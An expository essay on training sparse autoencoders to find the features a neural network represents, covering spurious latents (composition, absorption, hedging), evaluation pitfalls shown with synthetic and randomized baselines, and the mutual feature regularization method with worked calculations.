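# Training sparse autoencoders to learn the features a neural network has

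## What is a spurious feature in a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. The larger network, called the target network, is already trained and stays frozen. Each of its layers turns an input into a list of numbers called an activation vector, and the SAE learns to rebuild these vectors by adding up a few directions from a large set it has learned. Ideally, each direction matches something the target network represents, such as the language of a text or a word beginning with S. Some learned directions don't match anything the target network represents, and researchers have proposed several changes to SAE training to prevent this.

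Many neurons, the individual coordinates of the activation vector, respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes them a poor unit of study despite their simplicity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions overlap, and a readout along one picks up a little of the others.

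Overlap between features does limited damage if they are rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number represents two on/off features: h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is on, and a negative h means that the second is. This reading fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is independently on for 1% of inputs, both are on for one input in ten thousand. A linear readout does much worse, because it can't explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. A tool for undoing superposition therefore needs some nonlinearity.

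A *feature* is something the target network represents. A *latent* is one hidden unit of the SAE, and it is at best a candidate for a feature. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which obscures the question of whether a given latent corresponds to a feature. A *spurious latent* is one that corresponds to no feature, or to a wrong mixture or fragment of features.

### The autoencoder and its losses

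Let h be an activation vector. The encoder computes the latents' activations z, and the decoder turns them into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of U is a latent's encoder direction, which determines when that latent fires. Each column of D is a latent's decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction. Together, the columns form the *dictionary*, which is usually much wider than the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They chose this simple encoder over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because it scales better and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm could extract structure that the target network can't access.

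The classic training loss has two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the *reconstruction loss*, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second term is the L1 penalty, which here is the sum of the latents' activations, since none of them is negative. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction loss. Training also has to hold the decoder columns at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could make the penalty arbitrarily small without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every latent's activation and lengthening the columns to compensate.

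L1 penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, so training biases the activations downward. The TopK rule avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, and training minimizes reconstruction loss alone. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) trains several SAEs to learn similar features and uses TopK throughout.

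Four numbers recur in nearly every comparison of SAEs. Two of them are averages over inputs: the reconstruction loss just given, and *L0*, the number of latents active on one input. The other two are

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

loss recovered = (ℓ_zero − ℓ_SAE) / (ℓ_zero − ℓ_orig)

where h̄ is the mean activation and ℓ is the target network's own loss, for a language model its error in predicting the next token. ℓ_orig is that loss with the network left alone, ℓ_SAE the loss with ĥ in place of h, and ℓ_zero the loss with the activation set to zero.

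The loss recovered score depends on what replaces the activation in the baseline. Suppose the intact network has a loss of 3.0, the SAE raises it to 3.2, and zeroing the activation raises it to 8.0. The score is (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0), or 0.96. Some researchers substitute the mean activation instead of zero, which typically raises the loss less. If that gave a loss of 4.0, the same SAE would score 0.80. Shi and colleagues therefore treat scores with different baselines as incomparable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing a baseline by reporting the increase in loss, ℓ_SAE − ℓ_orig.

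No term in these formulas refers to features. Marks and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that copied its input would reconstruct it perfectly and reveal nothing. A low L0 rules out only this case.

### Real in what sense?

Whether a latent is spurious depends on what it was supposed to match, and here the literature is less unified than its vocabulary suggests.

A latent could correspond to a concept in the input data. Marks and colleagues take this view, and use "features of the input" to mean the atomic, human-understandable concepts that the data represent. A latent could instead correspond to a direction in the activations, one of the vectors that the target network actually adds together to form h. Shi and colleagues use "identification" to mean recovering those vectors from samples of h, up to their order, sign and scale. Or a latent could correspond to a direction that the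 target network's later computation uses. Braun and colleagues want this kind. They call a feature functionally important if it matters for explaining the network's behavior on its training distribution, and they worry that ordinary SAEs learn the structure of the dataset more than the structure of the computation.

A target network may merge two correlated concepts into one direction. An SAE that learns the merged direction represents the network correctly but fails to list the two concepts in the data separately. A concept can also be readable from a network's activations without the network using it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random one-layer networks make every pairwise AND of their inputs readable from the activations. A probe, which is a simple classifier fitted to the activations, would find "French and about dogs" in such a network, although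 no later computation relies on it.

The families of training methods aim at different targets in this list:

- Penalties that make several SAEs agree aim, by Marks and colleagues' own account, at concepts in the data. But the SAEs see only activations, so agreement bears most directly on activation directions. In synthetic tests the distinction vanishes, because the experimenter builds the activation vectors out of the concepts' directions.
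- Constraints on one SAE's weights, for example a penalty on decoder directions that lie too close together, aim at activation directions. They build in an assumption about how those directions are arranged.
- Losses that run through the rest of the target network aim at directions the later computation uses.

Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. We can compare training methods without settling this question, as long as we say which of the three targets each method hit or missed.

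### How a latent goes wrong

A *composed* latent combines several features into one. In a standard example, each object has one of three shapes and one of five colors. A dictionary with eight latents can represent each shape and color separately, with two latents active for any object. A dictionary with fifteen latents can instead represent each combination, such as "green circle", with only one active. The second dictionary is sparser but has no latent for green alone. Composition can also arise without sparsity pressure, because merging correlated features can itself lower the reconstruction error when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. Shi and colleagues discuss this effect under the name *hedging*.

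*Splitting* is the reverse, where one feature is spread over several latents. It is harder to diagnose, because a finer latent may match a real feature. If a wider SAE has separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts, the target network may distinguish those contexts too, but a lower loss is not evidence that it does. Shi and colleagues report a construction by Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieves a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. In the extreme case, as Braun and colleagues note, a large enough dictionary could devote one latent to each data point.

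In *absorption*, a general latent fails to fire exactly where a more specific one fires. The survey's example comes from work by Chanin and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. One latent fires on words that begin with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction also carries the first-letter information. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the general latent would see a clean "begins with S" detector and would not notice that it misses "short".

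Last, a *dead* latent never fires. In practice, researchers count a latent as dead if it stays inactive over a set amount of text, such as the 500,000 tokens (words or word pieces) that Braun and colleagues use. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to point at data the SAE reconstructs badly. Dead latents mislead less than the others because they add nothing to a reconstruction, but they waste capacity. Each also still has a decoder direction, which a comparison between two dictionaries will count unless someone removes it first.

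### Two features, one latent

Composition is a consequence of the training loss. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, each of length 1, and always fire together, each at strength 1. The activation is then w₁ + w₂ when they fire and zero otherwise.

With separate latents along w₁ and w₂, reconstructing w₁ + w₂ requires each to fire at 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A single latent whose decoder direction is the normalized sum, (w₁ + w₂)/√2, also reconstructs w₁ + w₂ exactly, but it fires at √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41.

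| Dictionary | Active latents | L1 penalty | Squared error | Squared error under TopK with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One composed latent | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is therefore lower for the composed latent at every positive λ. Explained variance and loss recovered are perfect for both dictionaries, and L0 is lower for the composed one, so no standard metric would reveal a problem.

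Demian Till raised this possibility as a criticism of the L1 penalty, and the forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested it on a network with four features in two pairs. The SAEs mostly learned combinations of features. One commenter on the post derived the same ratio of 2 to √2. Another objected that a different choice of axes could have generated the same activations, so the experimenters' axes cannot be identified from the data, and an SAE that finds another complete set of directions has arguably succeeded. The post's author conceded this for the first dataset, where the paired features always had equal strength.

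The objection seems right about the activation directions in the example above. If two features always fire together, the activations give no evidence that they are separate. To call the composed latent wrong, we would have to know how the data was generated or find that later layers read w₁ and w₂ separately.

The incentive remains even when the two features sometimes fire separately. Suppose the SAE has three latents: w₁, w₂ and the composed direction. A ReLU encoder can use the composed latent when both features are on and the single latents when only one is. The sparsity penalty, in units of λ, is still 1 for a feature alone, but falls from 2 to 1.41 for the pair. If the features fire at fixed strengths, the average penalty is therefore lower than with two latents whenever they sometimes fire together, *even if they are statistically independent*. However, the extra latent might be more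 useful for representing something else. Two independent features that are each on 1% of the time fire together on only one input in ten thousand, so a reduction of 0.59λ on those inputs will seldom justify a latent. Pairs that fire together often are more likely to justify one.

Absorption is the one-sided version and needs no spare latent. Suppose that feature 2 ("short") fires only when feature 1 ("begins with S") does. The first latent keeps its decoder direction along w₁, while the second latent's turns from w₂ to the normalized sum. The first latent can then stay off on inputs with both features, and the penalty again drops from 2 to 1.41 with perfect reconstruction. Shi and colleagues describe a continuous path from the correct dictionary to the absorbing one, along which reconstruction stays exact and the penalty falls steadily. They caution that this covers one family of solutions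 and does not prove that the best possible dictionary shows absorption.

TopK doesn't solve the problem in this example. With k = 1 it makes things worse, because separate latents lose half the activation while the composed latent loses nothing. With k = 2 it no longer favors the composed latent, but it doesn't favor the correct pair of latents either, because any two directions that can be added in positive amounts to give w₁ + w₂ reconstruct the data perfectly, and there are infinitely many such pairs. This is consistent with a finding by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, reported by Shi and colleagues, that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low and learn degenerate mixtures when it is too high.

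So reconstruction and sparsity do not, in general, determine a unique dictionary, and when they do favor one, it may be incorrect. Theoretical results in the survey support this. Cui and colleagues find that the optimal SAEs in their setting recover the true features only under strict sparsity conditions, and Tang and colleagues trace absorption and dead latents to the shape of the set of solutions. Neither result shows that every trained SAE must fail. Chen and colleagues prove that one SAE variant recovers the true features under assumptions about how the activations arise, and the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* found that a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the true features of a toy dataset.

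We generally don't know whether a real network's activations meet such favorable conditions, which is a reason to add another term to the loss. The term can be based on agreement between SAEs, constraints on the weights, or the target network's output, and it provides a further criterion for choosing among dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well. This only helps if the criterion favors the features the network actually has. In the two-feature example with an L1 penalty, a well-optimized SAE learns the same composed latent from any random starting point, so such SAEs would agree with each other even though the latent is spurious.

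## Does ordinary training produce spurious features?

The two-feature example shows that the training loss can favor a spurious latent, but not that this happens often. In 2024, when researchers proposed the first penalties against spurious latents, there was little evidence that it did. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used a network with only two hidden dimensions. Another forum report from that year studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on Othello, and found latents for only 9 of 180 features describing the state of the board. One reader replied that the network's natural features might not be board positions, so an SAE could miss them and still be right. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) later compared SAEs with linear probes on OthelloGPT and favored the SAEs for compositional features. Later experiments are larger and better controlled,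 so the two forum reports are now mainly of historical interest.

### Synthetic data with known features

The most direct test uses data whose features the experimenter chose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature directions fᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activation vectors as sparse sums of them:

x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

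Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is on and 0 if it is off, and cᵢ is a random strength. Features switch on independently, about 20 at a time. Earlier synthetic tests typically had about two features per dimension. This one has 32 per dimension, which is closer to the ratio of latents to dimensions in SAEs for language models.

They trained four kinds of SAE on this data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary from input to input. JumpReLU zeroes any latent below a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs train nested subsets of the latents to each reconstruct the input on their own. Every SAE had the correct size and sparsity, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction is above 0.8.

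When all features fired at the same rate, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also found almost none. Yet these three had an explained variance of about 0.67, which a researcher without access to the true features might well have accepted. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features. The other SAEs could reconstruct the data without finding them because 3,200 directions are a lot for a space of 100 dimensions. An encoder that picks 20 of them can approximate most vectors fairly well, whether or not those 20 directions generated the vector. Korznikov and colleagues conjecture that TopK's hard limit on every input makes the optimizer less likely to settle on directions that didn't generate the data.

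They also ran a long-tailed version, because real features probably fire at very different rates. In this version, the most common features are on for about one input in 16 and the rarest for about one in 300,000. All four SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three SAEs 7–9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

This second result is less serious than it seems. With these firing rates, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds only the common features has therefore found much of what happens on a typical input, although it is of little use for detecting something rare. This reasoning doesn't apply to the equal-rate result, because there no feature is more common than another.

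Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. They measured feature recovery by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), here the best cosine match for each true feature, averaged over features. With 100 active latents, TopK had an explained variance of 0.95 and an MMCS of 0.83, while BatchTopK had 0.89 and 0.49. The SAE with the best reconstruction also recovered features best, so explained variance was somewhat useful for ranking architectures, but BatchTopK recovered features poorly even with an explained variance near 0.9.

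### Absorption, hedging and the wrong L0

Features in language are correlated, unlike those in the 3,200-feature test, which fire independently. These correlations cause further errors, and David Chanin and several co-authors have studied three of them.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1 fired only together with feature 0. The latents for these two features showed absorption, while the other two latents remained correct, so the change in co-occurrence caused the absorption.

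In Gemma 2 2B, researchers measured how much first-letter information the latent for "short" carries. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "begins with S" direction that a linear probe finds, about a fifth of the similarity for the general "begins with S" latent. But the latent for "short" fires about five times as strongly as the general one, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction. Setting the latent for "short" to zero reduced the network's preference for the correct first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. When the researchers removed the "begins with S" component from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared.

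They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Their measure probably undercounts it. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of SAE evaluations, extended the measure after manual inspection turned up cases it missed, such as latents that absorb a feature only partially.

Unlike absorption, hedging doesn't depend on pressure toward sparsity. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives an example with a single latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature 1 is on for a quarter of inputs, and feature 2 is on for a fifth of those inputs and no others. Ideally, the latent would represent only feature 1, but the trained latent also contained a component of feature 2, about a quarter as large as its component of feature 1.

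A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Let the latent's direction be l = αw₁ + βw₂, with length 1, and let it reconstruct h as (h·l)l. The expected squared error is then

E‖h‖² − E(h·l)² = 0.30 − [0.20α² + 0.05(α + β)²]

The error is 0.05 for the pure latent, with α = 1 and β = 0. It is lowest, at about 0.038, for a mixed latent with β ≈ 0.24α. The mixed latent reconstructs feature 1 slightly less accurately, but it reconstructs part of feature 2 whenever feature 2 is on. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove the mixture in this case, because feature 2 never fires alone, so the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one. If the two features tend not to fire together, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other.

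Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tested for hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to each SAE and continued training with and without them. If an old latent had contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, its decoder direction should shift along the new latents' directions. At every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, the old latents shifted this way more than expected for random directions. The shift was much larger in narrow SAEs. Ordinary feature splitting may explain some of it, since a new latent that takes over some of an old latent's inputs would also move the old latent's direction. Still, changing the width looks like a poor remedy, because widening an SAE worsens absorption and narrowing it worsens hedging.

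An SAE with enough latents makes a similar error if too few of them can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025) generated data from 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The trained SAE's squared error at an L0 of 5 was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0.

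Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. On such a plot, the correct dictionary would have higher error than the incorrect one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction loss. Better optimization would therefore not help, because training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. When they raised L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training, the SAE kept many of its incorrect latents. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 recovered the features.

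Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents were most useful for classifying text at an L0 of around 200. Below that, decoder directions started to overlap much more, as they did in the synthetic data when L0 was too low. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. The evidence for a single correct L0 is mixed, though. In the absorption study, the cleanest first-letter latents appeared at an L0 of 25–100, depending on the layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

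### Near-random SAEs with near-normal scores

For a real language model there is no list of true features to check against, so researchers use indirect metrics. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether three common ones can tell a normal SAE from one that had little opportunity to learn features:

- Interpretability: a language model describes a latent after seeing the texts that activate it most. A second language model then uses the description to guess which of 100 texts activate the latent. The score is the share of correct guesses, so chance is 0.5.
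- Sparse probing: the experimenter picks the single latent that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how accurately that latent classifies them. Chance is again 0.5.
- Causal editing: the experimenter copies selected latent activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the network's answer about the country to Japan but leaves its answer about the language as French. The score averages success at the intended change and preservation of everything else.

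They compared normal SAEs with three handicapped versions. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial directions, so only the encoder and biases learn. A *soft-frozen decoder* can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A *frozen encoder* keeps random encoder directions, so training can set only the thresholds at which latents fire and what they add to the reconstruction. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. These are the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160:

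| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87 (0.88 in the body of the paper). According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder does well on probing and badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

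The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have essentially no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction r. It can therefore move to 0.8r + 0.6w, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature direction w perpendicular to r. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.31. Under that limit, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the objection weakens the result but does not overturn it.

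The frozen decoder is limited as a control for a different reason. Its encoder still learns, and interpretability and probing scores depend only on *when* a latent fires. Its good probing score shows that probing doesn't test the decoder directions, which is a serious flaw in a test for features, but it doesn't show that random firing patterns would do as well. The frozen encoder does test this, and trained SAEs beat it more clearly, scoring 0.72 against 0.64 on probing. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents score above 0.7 on interpretability.

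An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on editing, because it would fail to make the intended change but preserve everything else. On layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, one frozen JumpReLU baseline failed to train, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Similar editing scores in that setting are therefore very weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

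In 30 comparisons across layers, models and baselines, trained SAEs scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds (random starting points), so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good. I think the experiments show that a good score on these metrics isn't enough to establish that an SAE has found features, since SAEs with severely restricted directions score nearly as well. They don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not SAEs themselves.

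Frozen versions of TopK also score well on Gemma, so the researchers conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was probably an artifact of the simple setup. This inference goes too far. If the metrics can't detect whether an SAE has found features, these scores don't show that TopK failed to find them in Gemma.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the target network rather than the SAE. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They then trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the original and randomized networks and scored the latents' interpretability by a method similar to the one above.

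Among the larger models, trained and randomized networks had very similar scores, but among the smallest, the randomized networks scored lower. In a control where each word received a new random vector every time it occurred, scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the test does not give high scores to everything. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier experiments, on one-layer language models and on chess, in which SAEs or their interpretability scores distinguished trained networks from random ones.

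A random network can give interpretable latents because it doesn't destroy the structure of its input. If the input is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ) = Σᵢ cᵢ(Wfᵢ)

which is still a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation and find some evidence that random networks can even make their inputs look sparser. An SAE could then find a latent for, say, the word "river" in a network that has never learned anything. Whether this latent is spurious depends on the target. It matches a concept in the data and a direction in the activations, but it tells us nothing about computation that the network acquired in training.

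The latents did differ in a way that the scores didn't measure. In the randomized networks, most latents fired on one word or a few. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average interpretability score is poor evidence that SAEs have captured what a network has learned, not that SAEs fail to capture it.

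### How far this carries over to real SAEs

Some latents from ordinary SAEs have passed stronger tests than these. In the causal editing experiments on Gemma's layer 12, changing the activations of trained latents altered the network's answers in the intended way, with a score of 0.72, well above the floor of 0.5. This is good evidence that the latents carry information the network uses, but weaker evidence that each latent corresponds to one feature. For example, the latent for "short" has a verified causal effect on spelling, but the follow-up test traced that effect to a component that belongs to a different, more general feature. A causal test on a single latent can't distinguish a pure latent from a mixture unless the experimenter tests the components separately.

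The defender can also question the synthetic data, because with 32 random directions per dimension, features interfere heavily. Suppose a latent reads its feature by projecting the activation vector onto the correct direction. If 20 features of strength 1 are on in 100 dimensions, they add noise to the reading of any other feature, with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. Among the roughly 3,180 features that are off, about 40 would give a reading of at least 1 by chance, twice as many as are on. The same calculation for 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions gives a standard deviation of 0.26 and only about 5 false readings among 73,728 candidates. A trained network might reduce interference further by giving features that often occur together directions that overlap less. Interference may also explain why BatchTopK recovered all of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50 features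 at the correct L0 but almost none of the 3,200.

In other respects the synthetic data is too easy. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder, and the work on absorption and hedging supports this. Their SAEs also had the right number of latents and the right L0, neither of which anyone knows for a language model. Some of the differences from real data make recovery harder and others make it easier, and nobody has measured by how much, so the 7–9% recovery rate on synthetic data can't be used as an estimate of the share of features that an SAE finds in Gemma. Absorption is stronger evidence that ordinary training produces spurious latents in real networks, because the researchers could compare the latents with a known property of the input and check their effect on the network's output.

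## How does mutual feature regularization work?

Mutual feature regularization (MFR) trains several SAEs in parallel on the same activation vectors, with a penalty that grows as their dictionaries diverge. It also restarts any SAE whose initial weights leave too many latents inactive. Marks and colleagues hypothesize that a latent learned by several SAEs is more likely to be a feature of the input than one learned by a single SAE. This is plausible if SAEs trained from different seeds make different errors, because only the correct latents would then recur. The hypothesis fails for errors that every SAE makes, such as the composed latent in the two-feature example.

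Marks and colleagues found that, on synthetic data, latents shared by two independently trained SAEs tended to lie closer to true features. MFR makes this agreement a training objective. A match between SAEs trained separately is evidence of something in the data, but some matches under MFR may exist only because the loss rewards them.

### Co-training and mutual learning

Learning from agreement is much older than SAEs. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) classified web pages using few labeled examples. Each page had two "views": the words on the page and the words in links pointing to it. They trained one classifier on each view and used its predictions on unlabeled pages as extra training examples for the other. They proved that this can turn a weak classifier into an accurate one if, among other conditions, each view is sufficient to determine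 the label and the two views are independent given the label. An odd phrase that misleads the page-text classifier is then unlikely to have a counterpart in the links. But Blum and Mitchell note that the unlabeled data may provide no useful information if the two views are always identical.

The SAEs in MFR all receive the same activation vectors, so they have identical views. They differ only in their random starting weights and, in some experiments, in how many latents can be active. The co-training guarantee therefore doesn't apply to MFR.

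Mutual learning is more similar to mutual feature regularization, and it doesn't use separate views. In *Deep Mutual Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers in parallel from different starting weights. Each classifier minimized its error on the labels plus the average divergence between its predicted probabilities and those of the other classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, two copies of a small network trained together reached about 71% accuracy, compared with 69% for the same network trained alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that the networks don't simply reinforce each other's mistakes because the labels dominate training and limit how far the networks can drift from the correct answers.

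In MFR, the reconstruction loss has to play this role, but it is a weaker constraint than a classifier's labels because it doesn't identify the correct latents. In hedging, the loss can be lower for a spurious latent than for the correct one.

*Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition* (Qiao, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports that a term rewarding agreement can, on its own, make two networks collapse into each other, so that they no longer provide complementary information. The paper therefore adds a term that pushes the networks apart on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool one of the two. *Dual Student* (2019) describes the same collapse when a consistency constraint directly links two models. MFR has no term that keeps the SAEs different.

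### The training procedure

MFR uses TopK SAEs with *tied weights*, meaning that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder:

z = TopK(Uh + b)

ĥ = Uᵀz

Each latent therefore has a single direction, which determines both when it fires and what it adds to the reconstruction. Tying the weights halves their number and removes the need to hold the directions at length 1. Suppose h = cf for a feature direction f of length 1, and a latent has the direction sf, with no bias. The latent activates with value sc and adds s²cf to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction is correct only if s = 1.

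Training then goes as follows:

1. Initialize N SAEs from different seeds. Marks and colleagues used two SAEs on synthetic data, each with 512 latents and k = 36. On activations from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they used five SAEs with 3,072 latents each and k set to 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30.
2. At each step, run a batch of activation vectors through every SAE and compute the reconstruction losses.
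3. Early in training, measure how many latents are inactive in each SAE. If the measure reaches a threshold, replace that SAE's weights with new random ones.
4. Compute the similarity of every pair of dictionaries, add the resulting penalty to the reconstruction losses, and update all the SAEs.

The combined loss at step t is

loss = Σᵢ ‖h − ĥ⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + α(t) · [2 / N(N − 1)] · Σ_{i<j} (1 − MMCS(U⁽ⁱ⁾, U⁽ʲ⁾))

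The factor in square brackets turns the sum over pairs into an average. The weight α(t) rises from zero to a constant α during a short warmup.

### Restarting bad initializations

The restart rule deals with an exception to the hypothesis. When Marks and colleagues compared two ordinary SAEs on synthetic data, they found a cluster of latents that matched closely across the SAEs but resembled no true feature. A penalty for disagreement would not affect these latents, since they already match. An SAE had either about 15 such latents or about 5, depending on the run. The settings were the same in every run, so Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to the random starting weights.

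Latents in the cluster were significantly less likely to fire than others, so inactivity can serve as a warning sign, often within the first 100 training steps. One measure of it is

inactivity = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − k/n| / (k/n)

where n is the number of latents and pᵢ is the share of inputs on which latent i fires. (The published formula has Wxᵢ in place of pᵢ, but the accompanying description implies a firing rate.) If all latents fired equally often, each would fire on a share k/n of inputs and the measure would be 0. Marks and colleagues restart an SAE when it equals 1, which in code should presumably be "1 or more".

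This threshold is high. TopK keeps k latents on every input, so if some latents fire less than average, others must fire more. If a fraction d of the latents never fires and the rest fire equally often, the measure is 2d, so it reaches 1 only when half the latents are dead. A cluster of 15 dead latents among 512 would contribute only about 0.06. The rule must therefore be triggered by broader inactivity that accompanies the bad cluster early in training.

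The measure also can't distinguish a dead latent from a latent for a rare feature. In the long-tailed synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, the most frequent 43% of features account for nearly 99% of firings. An SAE that had learned all the features perfectly would have an inactivity of at least 2 × (0.99 − 0.43), or about 1.1, and the rule would restart it every time. Anyone who applies MFR to a language model should set the threshold from the data, for example by running several seeds for 100 steps and checking whether they fall into two groups. The exact formula seems to matter less, since every inactivity measure that Marks and colleagues tried identified the better initializations.

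### Computing the penalty by hand

Mutual learning can compare two classifiers output by output, because class 3 is the same class in both. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 3 in one SAE may correspond to latent 407 in another. MFR handles this by comparing each direction in one dictionary with its nearest neighbor in the other:

MMCS(V, W) = (1/|V|) Σ_{v∈V} max_{w∈W} cos(v, w)

Consider two dictionaries with two latents each:

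A = {(1, 0), (0, 1)}

B = {(1, 0), (0.8, 0.6)}

All four directions have length 1, so their cosines are dot products. A's direction (1, 0) has an exact match in B, with a cosine of 1. A's direction (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 with (1, 0) and 0.6 with (0.8, 0.6), so its best match is 0.6. The average from A to B is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

From B to A, (1, 0) again has an exact match. The direction (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 with (1, 0) and 0.6 with (0, 1), so its best match is 0.8. The average is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The results differ because both directions in B are closest to (1, 0), so (0, 1) doesn't affect the second average.

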